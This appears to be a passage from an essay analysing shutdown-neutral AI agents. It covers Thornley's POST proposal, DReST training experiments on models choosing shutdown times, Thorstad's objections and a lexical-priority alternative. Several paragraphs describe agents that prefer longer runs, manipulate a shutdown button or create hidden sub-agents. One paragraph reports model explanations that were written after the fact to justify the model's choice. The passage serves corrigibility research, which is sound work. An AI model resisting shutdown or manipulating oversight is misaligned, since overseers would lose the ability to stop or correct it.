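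An agent that chooses at random can trade down, which vetoes prevent. For example, an agent on course for late work that scores 9 might be offered early work that scores 5, and then late work that scores 7. If it tosses a coin each time, it has a one in four chance of accepting both swaps and ending up with 7 instead of 9. Thornley's policy of never choosing something worse than an option already turned down would prevent this, but DReST doesn't train agents to follow that policy, because they pick only one trajectory per round. None of these experiments offered a series of swaps.

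An even split is consistent with both indifference and incomparability, and the main results include no direct sweetening test. The indirect evidence favours incomparability. One prompt offers a score of 5 with early shutdown or 9 with late shutdown, and another offers 3 or 6. A model with one fixed scale would be unlikely to value both options exactly equally in most of 500 such prompts, particularly as the same models showed little randomness before training. They also distinguished between scores two points apart whenever the shutdown time was the same. A direct test would keep the early score at 5, offer late scores of 7 and 9 in separate questions, and check whether the split stayed the same.

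When these models choose a shutdown time, they behave as if they picked one drive at random and followed it. The tests with probabilities can't show whether the drives would veto each other or have their scores added together, because those tests never offer an action that raises one drive's score and lowers the other's. An action that lowered the early score by 1 and raised the late score by 3 would distinguish the two rules. Neutrality+ requires the model to take that action every time, whereas the veto rule leaves it unranked.

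All of this evidence comes from behaviour, so it doesn't show whether training has created a separate component for each shutdown time. If it has, suppressing the one for late shutdowns should make the model always choose the early time, without affecting the quality of its early work. The models' own explanations are a poor substitute for that test. In the April version, Llama wrote its reasons after its answer, and they supported whichever choice it had made about pressing the button. None of the four published examples mentions a lack of preference.

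### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents forgo useful work. He compares them to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he would be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. He forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each possible length but ignores its power to change the length.

The usefulness measure does not capture this loss. If the best early coin is worth 2 and the best late coin is worth 4, a fully neutral agent collects 3 on average and a default agent collects 4, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the late coin is worth 100, the averages are 51 and 100. With two lengths, a fully neutral agent never loses more than half of the available value, but Thorstad is right that the amount it loses has no upper limit.

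Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They chose it because an agent that maximised coins would have to prefer longer trajectories, which is what they want to prevent. The loss in ordinary usefulness should be small in tasks where the agent can't affect when it stops. It could be large in tasks where running for longer is a legitimate part of the job, such as a long project for which the agent may ask for more time.

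Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, but the agent may prefer something else once it has been asked. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also see a difference between obeying and ignoring them. Such an agent violates one of the theorem's six conditions, which is that it doesn't matter to the agent whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

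This is a good reply for agents that care about people's wishes, but Thornley intends POST as a failsafe for agents that don't. The proposal therefore depends on whether POST is easier to instil than good values. Thornley expects it to be, because POST is a simple condition and trainers can easily observe a trajectory's length. Cullen and colleagues list testing this as future work.

A reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents if that improves its results at every length. But the reply argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

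### An order of priority instead of a gap

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that AI safety requires incomplete preferences, but they mean the preferences of the person the AI system serves. In their game, a robot can make a decision for her, defer to her or do nothing. If it defers, she can let the decision go ahead or switch the robot off. They prove that the robot will always remain under her supervision if she is fully rational. If she isn't, it will remain under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants.

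A person forced to choose between incomparable options looks irrational, which gives the robot less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the robot to allow for gaps in her preferences. The robot can choose to do nothing in the game, but this is not its default when its own drives disagree.

For shutdown itself, they propose a strict order of priority. The robot first compares options by whether they obey an instruction to shut down, and considers its task only to break ties. If she has told it to shut down, no amount of success at the task makes up for carrying on. If she has told it to stay on, it prefers to stay on. Such a ranking can be complete, as dictionary order is. It gives one consideration absolute priority, whereas a veto committee lets every member block a change.

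If such a robot applied the priority strictly to expected values, it would give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion. A neutral agent wouldn't give up any of its work, at any shutdown time, merely to change when it shuts down.
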